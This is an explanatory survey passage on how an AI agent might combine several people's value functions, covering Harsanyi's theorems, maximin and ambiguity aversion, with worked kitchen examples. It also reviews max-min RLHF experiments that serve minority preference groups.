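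Range normalisation is even less suited to the worst-case rule. It gives the same range of scores to someone who is miserable in every state and someone who is comfortable in every state. The rule then protects whoever is furthest from their own best state, even if someone else is worse off.

Zilberstein and colleagues normalise the heart-transplant survey in this way, scaling every measure from 0 to 1 and making each person's weights sum to one. Everyone then gives 0 to an outcome that is worst on all six measures and 1 to one that is best on all six. Because the weights are then averaged, a person who cares a great deal about the results counts as much as one who hardly cares. In simulations with historical data, a policy optimised for this average reached 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the present system. The score is calculated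 from the same average weights, so this comparison doesn't test whether averaging them was right.

They also mention scaling each person's weights so that the squares of the weights, rather than the weights themselves, sum to one. The two methods are equivalent for one person but can give different averages across people. Suppose one participant cares only about the first of two measures and another cares equally about both. If the weights sum to one, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the first measure counts three times as much as the second. If the squares sum to one, the averages are about 0.85 and 0.35, and the first measure counts about 2.4 times as much. A change that improves the first measure by 0.1 and worsens the second by 0.27 is therefore good when the weights sum to one but bad when their squares do.

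Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer might use the caring coefficients to put people on the same scale, but they admit that the right values may be hard to find. If a designer does this and Ann's coefficient is twice Bob's, an observer can't tell whether the agent cares more about Ann or believes that her points are worth more. Even in the kitchen, where a step seems a natural common unit, treating it as the same for everyone is a choice, because a step is harder for someone on crutches.

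More information could reduce the need for such choices. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the paper Diamond objected to, Harsanyi argued that whether the weights on people's utilities are objective or a value judgement depends on how much we know about the individuals. Roberts likewise distinguishes meaningless comparisons from meaningful ones that we lack the information to make. In the second case, an agent might treat the unknown exchange rate as one more uncertainty and average over it.

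Calculating expected value can go wrong when the exchange rate between two people's points is uncertain, because the answer can depend on whose points the agent uses as the unit. Suppose one of Bob's points is worth either ten of Ann's or a tenth of one, with equal probability, and an action takes two points from Ann and gives one to Bob. In Ann's points, Bob's gain is worth 5.05 on average, so the action has an expected gain of 3.05. In Bob's points, with the same probabilities, each of Ann's points is worth 5.05 on average, so the action has an expected loss of 9.1.

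An agent faces a similar problem when it asks several advisers for the exchange rate and they disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, examined how to merge conflicting comparisons. Under mild conditions, if the comparisons include a meaningful zero, the merged comparison has to be a product of powers of the originals. With equal powers, rates of ten and one tenth merge to one, whichever person's points are the unit. If the comparisons cover only levels and differences, the agent has to adopt a single adviser's view.

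## When is the expected value the right score?

An agent that has put everyone's values on one scale still has to decide whether to average them. The best-known case for averaging comes from two arguments by Harsanyi. He was defending utilitarianism, but both arguments are also relevant to a list of candidate value functions. They use expected utility theory, for which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave axioms in the 1940s. Someone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles as if they gave each outcome a number U and preferred the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average, so an even chance of x or y scores ½·U(x) + ½·U(y).

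### The impartial observer

Mongin and Pivato give three premises for the impartial observer argument. First, the observer, who could turn out to be any of the people affected, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, even for gambles about who they will be. Second, the observer values a social state exactly as much as an equal chance of being each person in it, with that person's preferences. Third, once the observer knows which person they will be, they rank all gambles as that person does.

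Expected utility theory turns the equal chance into an average:

W(x) = (1/n)·[ u(x, 1) + … + u(x, n) ],

where u(x, i) is the observer's utility for being person i in state x. Since the observer then ranks gambles as person i does, u(x, i) is also a utility function for person i. W is therefore the average of everyone's utilities.

Rawls rejected the equal chances and wanted people in this position to use a worst-case rule, which Harsanyi attacked. Mongin and Pivato describe a milder change, in which the observer forms their own probabilities. The result is then a weighted average that differs for each possible observer. They consider this a serious gap, because the argument gives no way to determine which observer is right. The gap matters less for a cook who doesn't know who will come in next, because the cook faces a real lottery and the right weights are the actual chances, however hard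 they are to estimate.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument assumes that each person and the observer satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the observer follows the Pareto principle for gambles. Under this principle, the observer is indifferent between two gambles if everyone is, and prefers one gamble to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The argument doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else.

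To see why these conditions lead to a sum, take three outcomes for Ann and Bob. In utilities, one gives them (8, 0), another (0, 8), and the third (4, 4). A coin toss between (8, 0) and (0, 8) gives each of them an expected utility of 4, which is what they get from the third outcome. Both are indifferent, so the observer must be indifferent as well. But the observer also scores the coin toss by its average, and so

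W(4, 4) = ½·W(8, 0) + ½·W(0, 8).

The score at the midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends. The same reasoning works for other utilities and other odds, so W has to be a linear function of people's utilities:

W = a₁·U₁ + a₂·U₂ + … + aₙ·Uₙ + b.

The weights are positive because the observer prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. The theorem doesn't otherwise restrict their size.

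The proof doesn't depend on Ann and Bob being different people. U₁ and U₂ could be two guesses about what Ann values, and the Pareto principle would then require the agent to prefer whatever is better on one guess and no worse on the other. Any rule that isn't a weighted sum breaks at least one of the conditions. Ranking gambles by the lowest expected value breaks expected utility theory, because the coin toss scores 4 although both of its possible results score 0. The loss-only rule breaks the Pareto principle, because it doesn't count a gain to everyone as an improvement. This is a strong argument for the expected-value rule when the candidates are guesses about one person's values. When they represent different people's values, the argument depends on applying the Pareto principle to gambles, which Fleurbaey rejects, and expected utility theory to social choices, which Diamond rejects.

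The theorem also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.2, and they can bet one point on the weather. Each expects to gain 0.6 points, so the Pareto principle favours the bet. An observer who gives them equal weight sees one point change hands whatever the weather, so has no reason to favour it. Unequal weights don't help in general. Mongin and Pivato report a proof that if two people value outcomes differently but agree about at least one pair of prospects, the conditions can hold together only if both people have the same probabilities. An agent can avoid this conflict by using its own forecast to calculate everyone's expected value. It then respects what people would want if they shared its beliefs, which may not be what they want now.

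### What does the sum add up?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but deny that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, but the sum in the theorem is of numbers that predict people's choices between gambles, which may differ from well-being. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and that Ann and Bob are each indifferent between a certain 25 units and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being predicts this indifference, since √25 is 5 and so is the average of √0 and √100. With equal weights, Harsanyi's observer adds up these square roots. Giving both people 36 units scores 12, and giving one of them 100 and the other nothing scores 10, so the observer chooses 36 each. A utilitarian would choose the second option, because its total well-being is 100 rather than 72.

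Weymark surveyed the dispute in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (2012; chapter first published in 1991) and argued that even the linear form has no significance. Expected utility theory lets us represent Ann's preferences by U, but U³ ranks all her gambles in the same order. If we describe everyone by U³, the same observer with the same preferences no longer maximises a sum of these numbers.

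In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with someone who is already a utilitarian about certain outcomes and ranks them by total well-being. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. By the aggregation theorem, the extended ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities. Where there is no risk, it must agree with the ranking by total well-being. So for two people with well-being w₁ and w₂, there must be increasing functions with

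f(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂).

Moving a unit of well-being from one person to the other doesn't change the left side, so on the right f₁ must lose exactly what f₂ gains, whatever levels the two people start from. Given continuity and enough variety in people's well-being, f₁ and f₂ must then be straight lines with the same slope. Utility is therefore well-being measured with a different unit and zero point, and anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must maximise a weighted sum of well-being.

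The square roots in Ann and Bob's case aren't linear, so no utilitarian of this kind could exist there. Somebody who wanted to maximise Ann and Bob's total well-being would have to overrule their shared caution about gambles or give up expected utility theory. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian who would defend that. They take objections to the conditions more seriously, and concede that the weights may be unequal.

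Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks the dispute is mostly about words. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the cube's side, but not if it refers to its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. In her view, "well-being" was similarly vague before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better, but had no definite scale for how much better. Harsanyi then proposed a scale and showed that, on that scale, the overall good is a sum of individuals' well-being. If she is right, the extra assumptions of Fleurbaey and Mongin concern a quantity that nobody has identified. She accepts, however, that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

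Harsanyi's argument supports adding up value functions only if they match people's choices between gambles. In the kitchen example, two steps count as exactly twice as bad as one. If a student would rather take six steps for certain than toss a coin between none and ten, the step count isn't her utility in Harsanyi's sense. The agent's designer would have to rescale it before using his theorem to justify the average.

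### Not knowing who has which values

An agent may know what kinds of people it is acting for without knowing who is who. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner used this kind of ignorance to argue for equal incomes. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof interesting and elegant. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, presents a more general version by Sen, in which equal shares maximise expected social welfare under four assumptions: (1) the total to divide is fixed; (2) each person's utility function is concave, so an extra unit never adds more than the one before; (3) social welfare is a symmetric, concave and increasing function of people's utilities, such as their sum; and (4) every way of matching utility functions to people is equally likely.

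Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between two people. One of them gets a utility of √x from x units and the other gets 2√x, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The table gives the sum of their utilities.

| Division | Larger share goes to √x | Larger share goes to 2√x | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 21.21 | 21.21 | **21.21** | **21.21** |
| 60 and 40 | 20.40 | 21.82 | 21.11 | 20.40 |
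| 80 and 20 | 17.89 | 22.36 | 20.12 | 17.89 |

With even odds, each person's expected utility from x units is 1.5·√x, so the two people look identical to the agent. Because this function is concave, an extra unit adds more expected utility if it goes to whoever has less. If the functions were x and 2x, every division would have an expected total of 150, and the agent would have no reason to favour an equal one.

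Equal shares have only a small advantage. Equal shares of 99 units have an expected total of 21.11, about the same as 60 and 40 out of 100. If sharing equally used up much more than one unit, the agent would do better to accept the 60/40 division. Lerner assumes a fixed total to divide, so sharing equally uses up nothing.

The worst-case rule, which here compares the lowest possible totals, also leads to equal shares. Their total is 21.21 whichever person has which function, and any other division could give a lower total. As Stewart explains, Sen proved this in general without assuming equal probabilities, as long as each person could have any of the functions and utilities have a lower limit. If the candidate set instead has a separate entry for each person, the agent still divides equally, because anyone with less than 50 units might have the function √x and so a utility below 7.07.

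Under the loss-only rule, the result depends on the starting point. If the two people already have 60 and 40 units, moving to equal shares takes ten units from the person with 60. That person loses 0.67 or 1.35 points, depending on their function, so the expected loss is about 1.01. The agent therefore leaves the division at 60 and 40, and it would leave a division of 90 and 10 unchanged for the same reason.

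### Ignorance and equal probabilities

Critics of Lerner mostly attacked the step from not knowing who is who to treating every match as equally likely. The economist I. M. D. Little wrote in 1950 that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and J. de V. Graaff made the same complaint a few years later. Critics also objected to the way Lerner's original version adds up utilities. Stewart connects these objections with Friedman (1947), *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, and notes that Sen's version answers some of them because it doesn't require welfare to be a sum.

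*Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism* (Thistle, 2007) relaxes several of the assumptions at once, including equal probabilities and the requirement of exactly as many utility functions as people. Thistle finds a trade-off between how far utilities can be measured and compared, and how much an evaluator must know about who has which function.

Stewart asks what remains of the theorem if ignorance means not favouring any probabilities over others. Instead of one probability distribution over the possible matches, he uses the set of all of them. Whether equal shares are best then depends on the agent's rule for choosing with a whole set. If it judges each division by the lowest expected total in the set, equal shares are among the best choices, and they are the only best choice if social welfare is strictly averse to inequality. If it judges each division by the highest expected total,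 another division can be better than equal shares. A more permissive rule allows any division that is best under at least one distribution in the set, which always includes equal shares but can also include very unequal ones.

In Stewart's example, we have 100 dollars to divide between two people. One has the utility function x and the other √x, but we don't know which. If we give one person 99.75 and the other 0.25, total utility is 100.25 when the larger share goes to the person with the function x, and about 10.24 when it goes to the other. Equal shares give 57.07 either way. The permissive rule allows the unequal division because the set includes the distribution on which the larger share is certain to go to the person with the function x. Stewart presents this as a possible reason to doubt that whatever we may choose in ignorance is fair. So Little and Graaff were partly right, but complete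 ignorance does lead to equal shares under some reasonable rules.

An agent that starts with the set of all probabilities also can't learn who has which function. Stewart acknowledges that if every probability is possible at the start, every probability is still possible after any amount of evidence. He sees no problem with this for a single hypothetical choice, but an agent that watches two people spend their money for a year ought to form some view about who has which function.

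### Large stakes and unequal results

Lerner's agent shares equally only because it doesn't know which person has which utility function. Once it knows, it would give 80 units to the person with 2√x and 20 to the other under the expected-value rule, for a total utility of 22.36. If the more responsive person had the function 10√x, that person would get 99 units. Someone whose illness halves the benefit they get from each unit would receive less than a healthy person for that reason alone.

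Expected value doesn't penalise the spread of the results. With 80 and 20 units, the two people end up with utilities of 17.89 and 4.47. An agent that wanted to help the worse-off person as much as possible would instead give 80 units to the person with √x and 20 to the other. Both would then have a utility of 8.94, but total utility would fall from 22.36 to 17.89.

Averaging already favours sharing when utility functions are concave, because extra units are then worth more to people who have few. An agent that accepts a lower total utility to make utilities more equal must break one of Harsanyi's conditions. Mongin and Pivato describe one way to do this, which is to treat the lottery over who the observer will be differently from lotteries over outcomes. The score then becomes a sum of transformed utilities, and a concave transformation favours people with poor prospects. The agent doesn't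 need this change when it is weighing several candidate utility functions for a single person, because only one of them is real.

Even then, one candidate can dominate the rest. Suppose an agent finds leftovers in a shared fridge. They are worth five points to an ordinary user, but there is one chance in a thousand that the next user has a weak immune system and would lose 10,000 points by eating them. Leaving them has an expected value of

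0.999·5 − 0.001·10,000 = −5.005,

so the agent throws them out. If the loss were 1,000 points, the expected value would be about +4 and the agent would leave them. The choice turns on whether the loss is above or below 4,995 points, and it is hard to imagine anyone measuring it that precisely.

The best reply to the objection is that the agent is right to throw the food out if the loss is that large. The other rules don't handle the case better. Under the worst-case rule, the agent would throw the food out even if the chance were one in a billion, and under the loss-only rule, with losses measured from the initial state, it would leave the food there.

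A designer who distrusts such large numbers can use range normalisation, as Edi Karni did in a version of the impartial observer argument that Mongin and Pivato cite. A candidate with a probability of 0.001 can then change the score by at most 0.001. If five points are half a per cent of an ordinary user's range, they add about 0.005 to the score, so the agent leaves the food in the fridge however dangerous it is. As with the peanut sauce, normalisation hides real stakes as well as exaggerated ones.

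Expected utility theory also limits each person's utilities, but not how they compare with other people's. In the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin use, people's preferences are continuous over all possible gambles, so their utility functions must have an upper and a lower limit. Otherwise someone could construct a gamble with a ½ chance of 2 points, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8 and so on, whose expected value would be infinite. These limits rule out infinite scores for any one person, but one person's limit could still be a million times another's, because the theory doesn't fix the unit for comparing them.

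### When the probabilities are wrong

The expected-value rule gives a single number whether the probabilities come from years of observation or from a guess, and the calculation doesn't show whether they are reliable. Suppose the agent with 100 units to divide becomes 90 per cent sure, for bad reasons, that the first person has the function 2√x. It gives that person 74.9 units and expects a total of 21.95. If the chance is really 50 per cent, the true expected total is 20.50, less than the 21.21 expected from equal shares.

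An agent can at least check how far its probabilities could move before it would choose differently. The cook thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the next student liked coriander. Adding it would gain her ten points if she did and lose her one if she didn't. It therefore has the higher expected value whenever the chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, so the cook's estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

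In the division problem, how much an imprecise probability matters depends on the utility functions. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of the first person being the more responsive one lies between 40 and 60 per cent. With the functions √x and 2√x, the best division at 60 per cent is 56.6 and 43.4, and equal shares fall short of it by less than 0.05 points, so the agent may as well divide equally. With Stewart's functions, x and √x, an error of a few percentage points can reverse who gets almost all the money. The best division is already about 95 and 5 when the chance is 55 per cent. At 60 per cent, equal shares fall short of the best division by more than seven points, but if the chance is actually 40 per cent, that division gives nearly everything to the person who is probably less responsive.

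Varying the probabilities can't reveal a candidate that is missing from the list, such as a student who is allergic to coriander.

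## When is the worst case the right score?

An agent that doesn't trust its probabilities can mostly avoid them by using the worst-case rule, which only requires it to know which candidates are possible. Three well-known ideas lead to a formula of this kind, but they are answers to different questions, so a good reason to accept one may not be a reason to accept the others.

### Three ideas with one formula

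In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions in which nobody can say how probable the different states of the world are. His approach led to a rule that decision theorists call maximin, which judges an action a by its worst result:

min U(a, ω) over all possible states of the world ω.

Rawls was concerned with people rather than states of the world. His difference principle allows inequalities in income and other social goods only if they benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. In its simplest form, it judges a social arrangement by

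min uᵢ over all groups i.

This doesn't require any uncertainty, since everyone may know which group is worst off.

Somebody may also have probabilities but be unable to settle on one set of them. For this case, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, score an action by its lowest expected value over a set C of probability distributions:

min Σ P(ω)·U(a, ω) over all P in C.

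The meaning of Alamdari and colleagues' worst-case rule depends on what the candidate value functions represent. If they are guesses about one person's values, it is Wald's rule. If each candidate is a different person's known value function, the rule gives priority to the worst off, as Rawls did. But Rawls compared groups by their long-term shares of social goods, and he put basic liberties first.

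The formula has a single distribution P, used only to identify which candidates have zero probability, so it differs from Gilboa and Schmeidler's. The two formulas agree if C contains every probability distribution over the listed candidates, because one of these distributions gives all the weight to the worst candidate.

When the list contains several guesses about each of several people, the formula combines Wald's caution about uncertainty with Rawls's priority for the worst-off. It scores a state by the lowest value that any guess assigns to any person. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that both flatmates value a curry at 10, and otherwise one of them values it at 0. The expected lowest value is 9, but the worst-case score is 0. A designer who wants to protect the worse-off flatmate can use the expected lowest value instead, without being so pessimistic about what the flatmates like.

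### The axioms for a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from preferences between acts. An act gives a lottery over outcomes for each state of the world, and a constant act gives the same lottery in every state. To mix two acts, we choose between them by a lottery with known odds. The axioms are:

- Completeness and transitivity: the chooser can rank any two acts, and the rankings are consistent.
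- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- Non-degeneracy: the chooser prefers some act to another.
- Certainty-independence: f is better than g exactly when a mixture of f with a constant act is better than the same mixture of g with that act.
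- Uncertainty aversion: if f and g are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The stronger independence axiom of expected utility theory covers mixtures with every act. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken it because mixing can protect the chooser against not knowing the probabilities. Suppose soup with coriander is worth 10 points to a student who likes it and 0 to one who doesn't, and plain soup is worth the reverse. The cook knows only that the chance of the student liking coriander is between 30 and 70 per cent, so each soup has a lowest expected value of 3. If the cook tosses a fair coin, the student can expect 5 points whatever their taste, so the coin toss is better than either soup. The stronger axiom would require all three options to be equally good, because the two soups are. Mixing with a constant act can't provide this protection, so the weaker axiom still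 covers those mixtures.

A chooser who satisfies the axioms behaves as if they had some set C, but the axioms don't determine how large C should be. Its size can change the decision. Suppose that, of the five people at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 who share a tool, the first four are equally likely to need it next. If the chance that the person at 10 needs it next is between 10 and 30 per cent, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule puts the tool at 2, as the expected-value rule does. If the range is 10 to 60 per cent, their rule puts it at 5.75, where the average distance to the first four people equals the distance to the fifth, so the expected distance is the same whatever the chance is. If C contains every distribution over the five people, the tool goes to 5, as it does under the worst-case rule.

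### Rawls's conditions and Harsanyi's flight

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls recommends maximin for some choices, not all. He considers it reasonable when the chooser has no good basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst results of the other options hard to accept. He thought these conditions hold in the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be.

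An agent deciding whether to clean up traces of peanut might meet these conditions. It may know nothing about the next cook, one more cleaning step matters little, and leaving the peanut could make someone ill. The coriander decision differs because the cook had an estimate of the odds, much to gain and little to lose. The worst-case formula uses the minimum in both cases.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there, with a very small chance of a fatal crash. Under maximin, you compare only the worst outcomes, dying in a crash and having a dull job, so you stay in New York however safe the flight is. Harsanyi thought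 it irrational to let such an unlikely event decide the choice. He made the same objection to maximin in the original position, where people who follow it act as if they were certain to be the worst-off member of society.

The flight doesn't meet Rawls's conditions, because you could estimate the risk from accident records and the better job matters to you. The example therefore refutes maximin only as a rule for every decision, but the worst-case formula is such a rule. Maximin would also be hard to apply consistently, because you could die in New York too, perhaps while crossing the street. If you include that possibility, the worst result is the same for both jobs, and maximin gives you no reason to prefer either.

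Even when Rawls's conditions seem to hold, the expected-value rule often leads to the same choice as the worst-case rule. In the peanut example, it favoured the extra cleaning whenever the chance of an allergy was above 2 per cent. The rules disagree only if the chance is lower, and an agent that knows the chance is lower is no longer ignorant of the probability. The worst-case rule is therefore easiest to defend when the agent can't tell whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent.

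Harsanyi also criticised Rawls's priority for the worst off using a case with little uncertainty. A doctor has enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle seems to favour the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls had written in 1974 that he meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients. This answers the objection, but it also means his argument gives little support for a household robot that always serves the worst-off resident.

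In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) thinks people often mistake the dispute for a technical disagreement about decision theory. In his view, Rawls left out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone to represent an impersonal point of view. If Moehler is right, the flight example can show that maximin is a poor rule for personal risks, but it can't settle what people owe one another.

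### Partial ignorance behind the veil

People behind the veil of ignorance might have some idea of the probabilities without being sure of them. *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson, 2019) explores this possibility as a compromise between Rawls, who gave them no probabilities, and Harsanyi, who gave them equal ones.

He explains it with two coins. You know the first is fair and the second has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You may think heads is equally likely with both coins and still prefer to bet on the fair one, as many people do in similar experiments. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

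Stefánsson argues that it is a form of risk aversion about the chance of winning. The fair coin definitely gives you a 50 per cent chance, while the other coin gives you a chance of either 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose a 50 per cent chance is worth seven points to you and a certain win is worth ten. Betting on the fair coin is then worth seven points, and betting on the other is worth five on average.

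He adds a premise from the philosopher Lara Buchak: someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitude to risk should be as cautious as is reasonable. Since reasonable people are often averse to ambiguity, he concludes that people behind the veil should be too. They would then rank a distribution D, in which a share αᵢ of the people belongs to group i, by

Σ αᵢ·u(i, D).

Here u(i, D) is the value of being in group i when welfare is distributed as in D. In his example, being in the better-off group is worth 9 and being in the worse-off group is worth 4 if we ignore how the rest of society fares. When half the people are in each group, these values fall to 3 and 2, so the distribution scores their average, 2.5. Being in the better-off group would count for more if everyone belonged to it.

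This is a form of egalitarianism, but it doesn't give the worst off absolute priority. The better-off group still counts in the sum, so a gain for its members alone can raise the score. Rawls's conclusion requires more complete ignorance. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, people who are averse to ambiguity use maximin only if they regard every distribution as possible, and Stefánsson assumes that they know more than this.

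The argument also depends on whether ambiguity aversion is appropriate when choosing for society. Stefánsson cites Fleurbaey's view that it may be reasonable in personal choices but not in social ones, and notes that other critics consider it irrational in general. He accepts that readers might instead conclude that arguments from the veil of ignorance are too sensitive to modelling choices to settle the dispute.

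### Small probabilities and ties

For the five people on a line, the worst-case rule puts the tool at 5. If the person at 10 moves out, the rule moves the tool to 1.5, even if that person had only a one-in-a-million chance of needing it. Until that person leaves, the other four walk an average of 3.5 steps instead of one, so that someone who will almost certainly never need the tool would walk 5 steps instead of 8.5.

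An agent that learns from people's answers may never rule out any candidate set of values. The Bradley–Terry model, which allows for inconsistent answers, gives every answer a positive probability. So under Bayes' rule, a candidate that starts with a positive probability keeps one, however many answers count against it.

If a designer ignores candidates with a probability below some limit, such as 1 per cent, the score depends on how the designer divides up the list. A candidate at 1.5 per cent would count, but if the designer split it into two almost identical candidates at 0.75 per cent each, neither would.

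The rule also ignores gains for everyone except the worst off, which is why a sixth person whom the agent couldn't help made every position of the tool score the same. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing how the next worst-off person fares, so the tool goes to 5.

But leximin helps only with exact ties. Suppose the sixth person gains a thousandth of a point for every step the tool moves towards 10. Under leximin, the agent moves it to 10, although this takes it five steps further from four people. Leximin is also hard to use in the agent's reward. When values can vary continuously, a designer can't give every possible situation a single number that preserves leximin's ranking. With finitely many situations, a designer could number them from worst to best, but these numbers wouldn't show how many steps the agent should take to move up one rank.

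### Plans that change with new information

New information can make an agent abandon a plan even if it expected to receive that information. For example, the cook has left the salt on a high shelf. If the next user is a short student, the value is −14 with the salt left there and −10 if the cook takes two steps to put it back. But the next user might be someone on crutches, for whom the value is −20 wherever the salt is. A note by the door will tell the cook whether the next user is on crutches.

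Before the cook reads the note, a plan to return the salt if the next user isn't on crutches gains nothing under the worst-case rule. The worst case is −20 with or without that plan, and returning the salt takes two steps. If the note then rules out crutches, those two steps gain four points, so the cook returns the salt after all. Under the expected-value rule, the cook wouldn't change plans, because the possibility of crutches adds the same amount to both plans' expected values.

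Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can lead to reversals even when no option takes effort. This case adapts a puzzle by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. Of 90 residents, 30 eat only fish, and the other 60 eat only rice or only curry, in unknown proportions. There is already curry in the fridge, and the cook can add either fish or rice for the next resident, who is equally likely to be any of the 90. If the cook adds rice, the probability that the resident will have something to eat is exactly two thirds. With fish, it could be as low as one third, so the cook plans to add rice.

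Then the cook learns that the resident doesn't eat curry. If the cook updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule, the lowest chance that the resident eats rice is now zero, while the lowest chance that they eat fish is still one third, so the cook switches to fish. If the cook had learned that the resident does eat curry, fish and rice would have been equally good. The cook planned to add rice despite knowing in advance that, whatever the news was, fish would be at least as good by the worst-case rule.

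### Training a chatbot for the worst-served group

Researchers have tested the worst-case rule on preferences learned from data. Ordinary RLHF trains a chatbot with a single reward model for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how far the resulting chatbot falls short, for a given group, of one trained for that group alone. They proved that this shortfall is at least a constant times

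ε·(1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The minimum shortfall is therefore larger for small groups with unusual tastes. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. However, any single chatbot must fall short for some group if different groups would be best served by different chatbots, and this includes theirs. Their method can only change which group loses and how much.

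The method sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their answers, refitting each model to its group, and repeating. Then, during training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

In a first experiment, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A small language model trained with a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min version wrote positive and short ones. Both groups were easy to satisfy at once because the majority cared little about length and the minority cared little about tone.

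The second experiment used a larger model and three pairs of groups. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, simulated the users. The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with group A's figure first in each cell and group B's second.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
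| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| Single reward, ten A for each B | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The majority lost almost nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues also tried ratios of two to one and six to one, and group A's best result with a single reward was never more than about one point above the max-min result. There were only 50 test prompts, so a one-point difference means little. The gain for group B is less certain than it looks, because the reward models for the max-min method seem to have come from equal numbers of A and B users, which makes the second row the fairer comparison. In that row, group B gained 8 points in the first pair but only 2 or 3 in the others.

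A minority's share of the data matters a great deal. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied this share in *SharedRep-RLHF* and compared the max-min method with one that also learns what the groups have in common. In the film review test, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the maths test, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score.

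| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so much of the shortfall came from errors in the learned rewards. When each group has its own reward model, that model learns only from the group's answers, and Mukherjee and colleagues show that its error bound grows as the group shrinks. The worst-case rule can therefore depend most on the group with the least data. Sharing data between groups helped when the minority was small, but the groups in these tests had something in common to learn. When the minority was 20 per cent, the original method did better on maths. *PAFO* (2026) also shares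 data, first training a reward model on all users and then continuing with the minority's answers.

Comparisons also can't show which group is worst off, however much data is collected. The worst-case rule needs reward levels that can be compared across groups, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards within each group. Adding five points to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change the model's predictions, but it could change which group the chatbot learns to serve.

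*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) avoids comparing rewards by minimising the largest prediction error of any group. But a large error doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. The usual error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can get its average error below about 0.69, whereas the error for a group that splits 90 to 10 can be as low as about 0.33. Training might therefore keep focusing on the evenly split group even when its error can't be reduced further. The paper also warns that minimising the worst error can harm average performance, and suggests a weighted compromise between the two.

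Training a model on the lowest group's reward doesn't always raise the lowest group's score. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a small language model to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, and combined the countries' rewards in several ways. In one test, the model ranked the possible answers and earned points for putting them in the right places. When it was trained on the average reward, the average score was 0.58 and the lowest country's score was 0.47. When it was trained on the minimum reward, these fell to 0.53 and 0.44.

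Training on the minimum did better in another test, in which the model predicted the share of people who chose each answer. With one of the training rewards, the lowest rank correlation for any country was 0.33, compared with 0.29 for training on the average. Srewa and colleagues report no margins of error for these results, so small differences may be due to chance.

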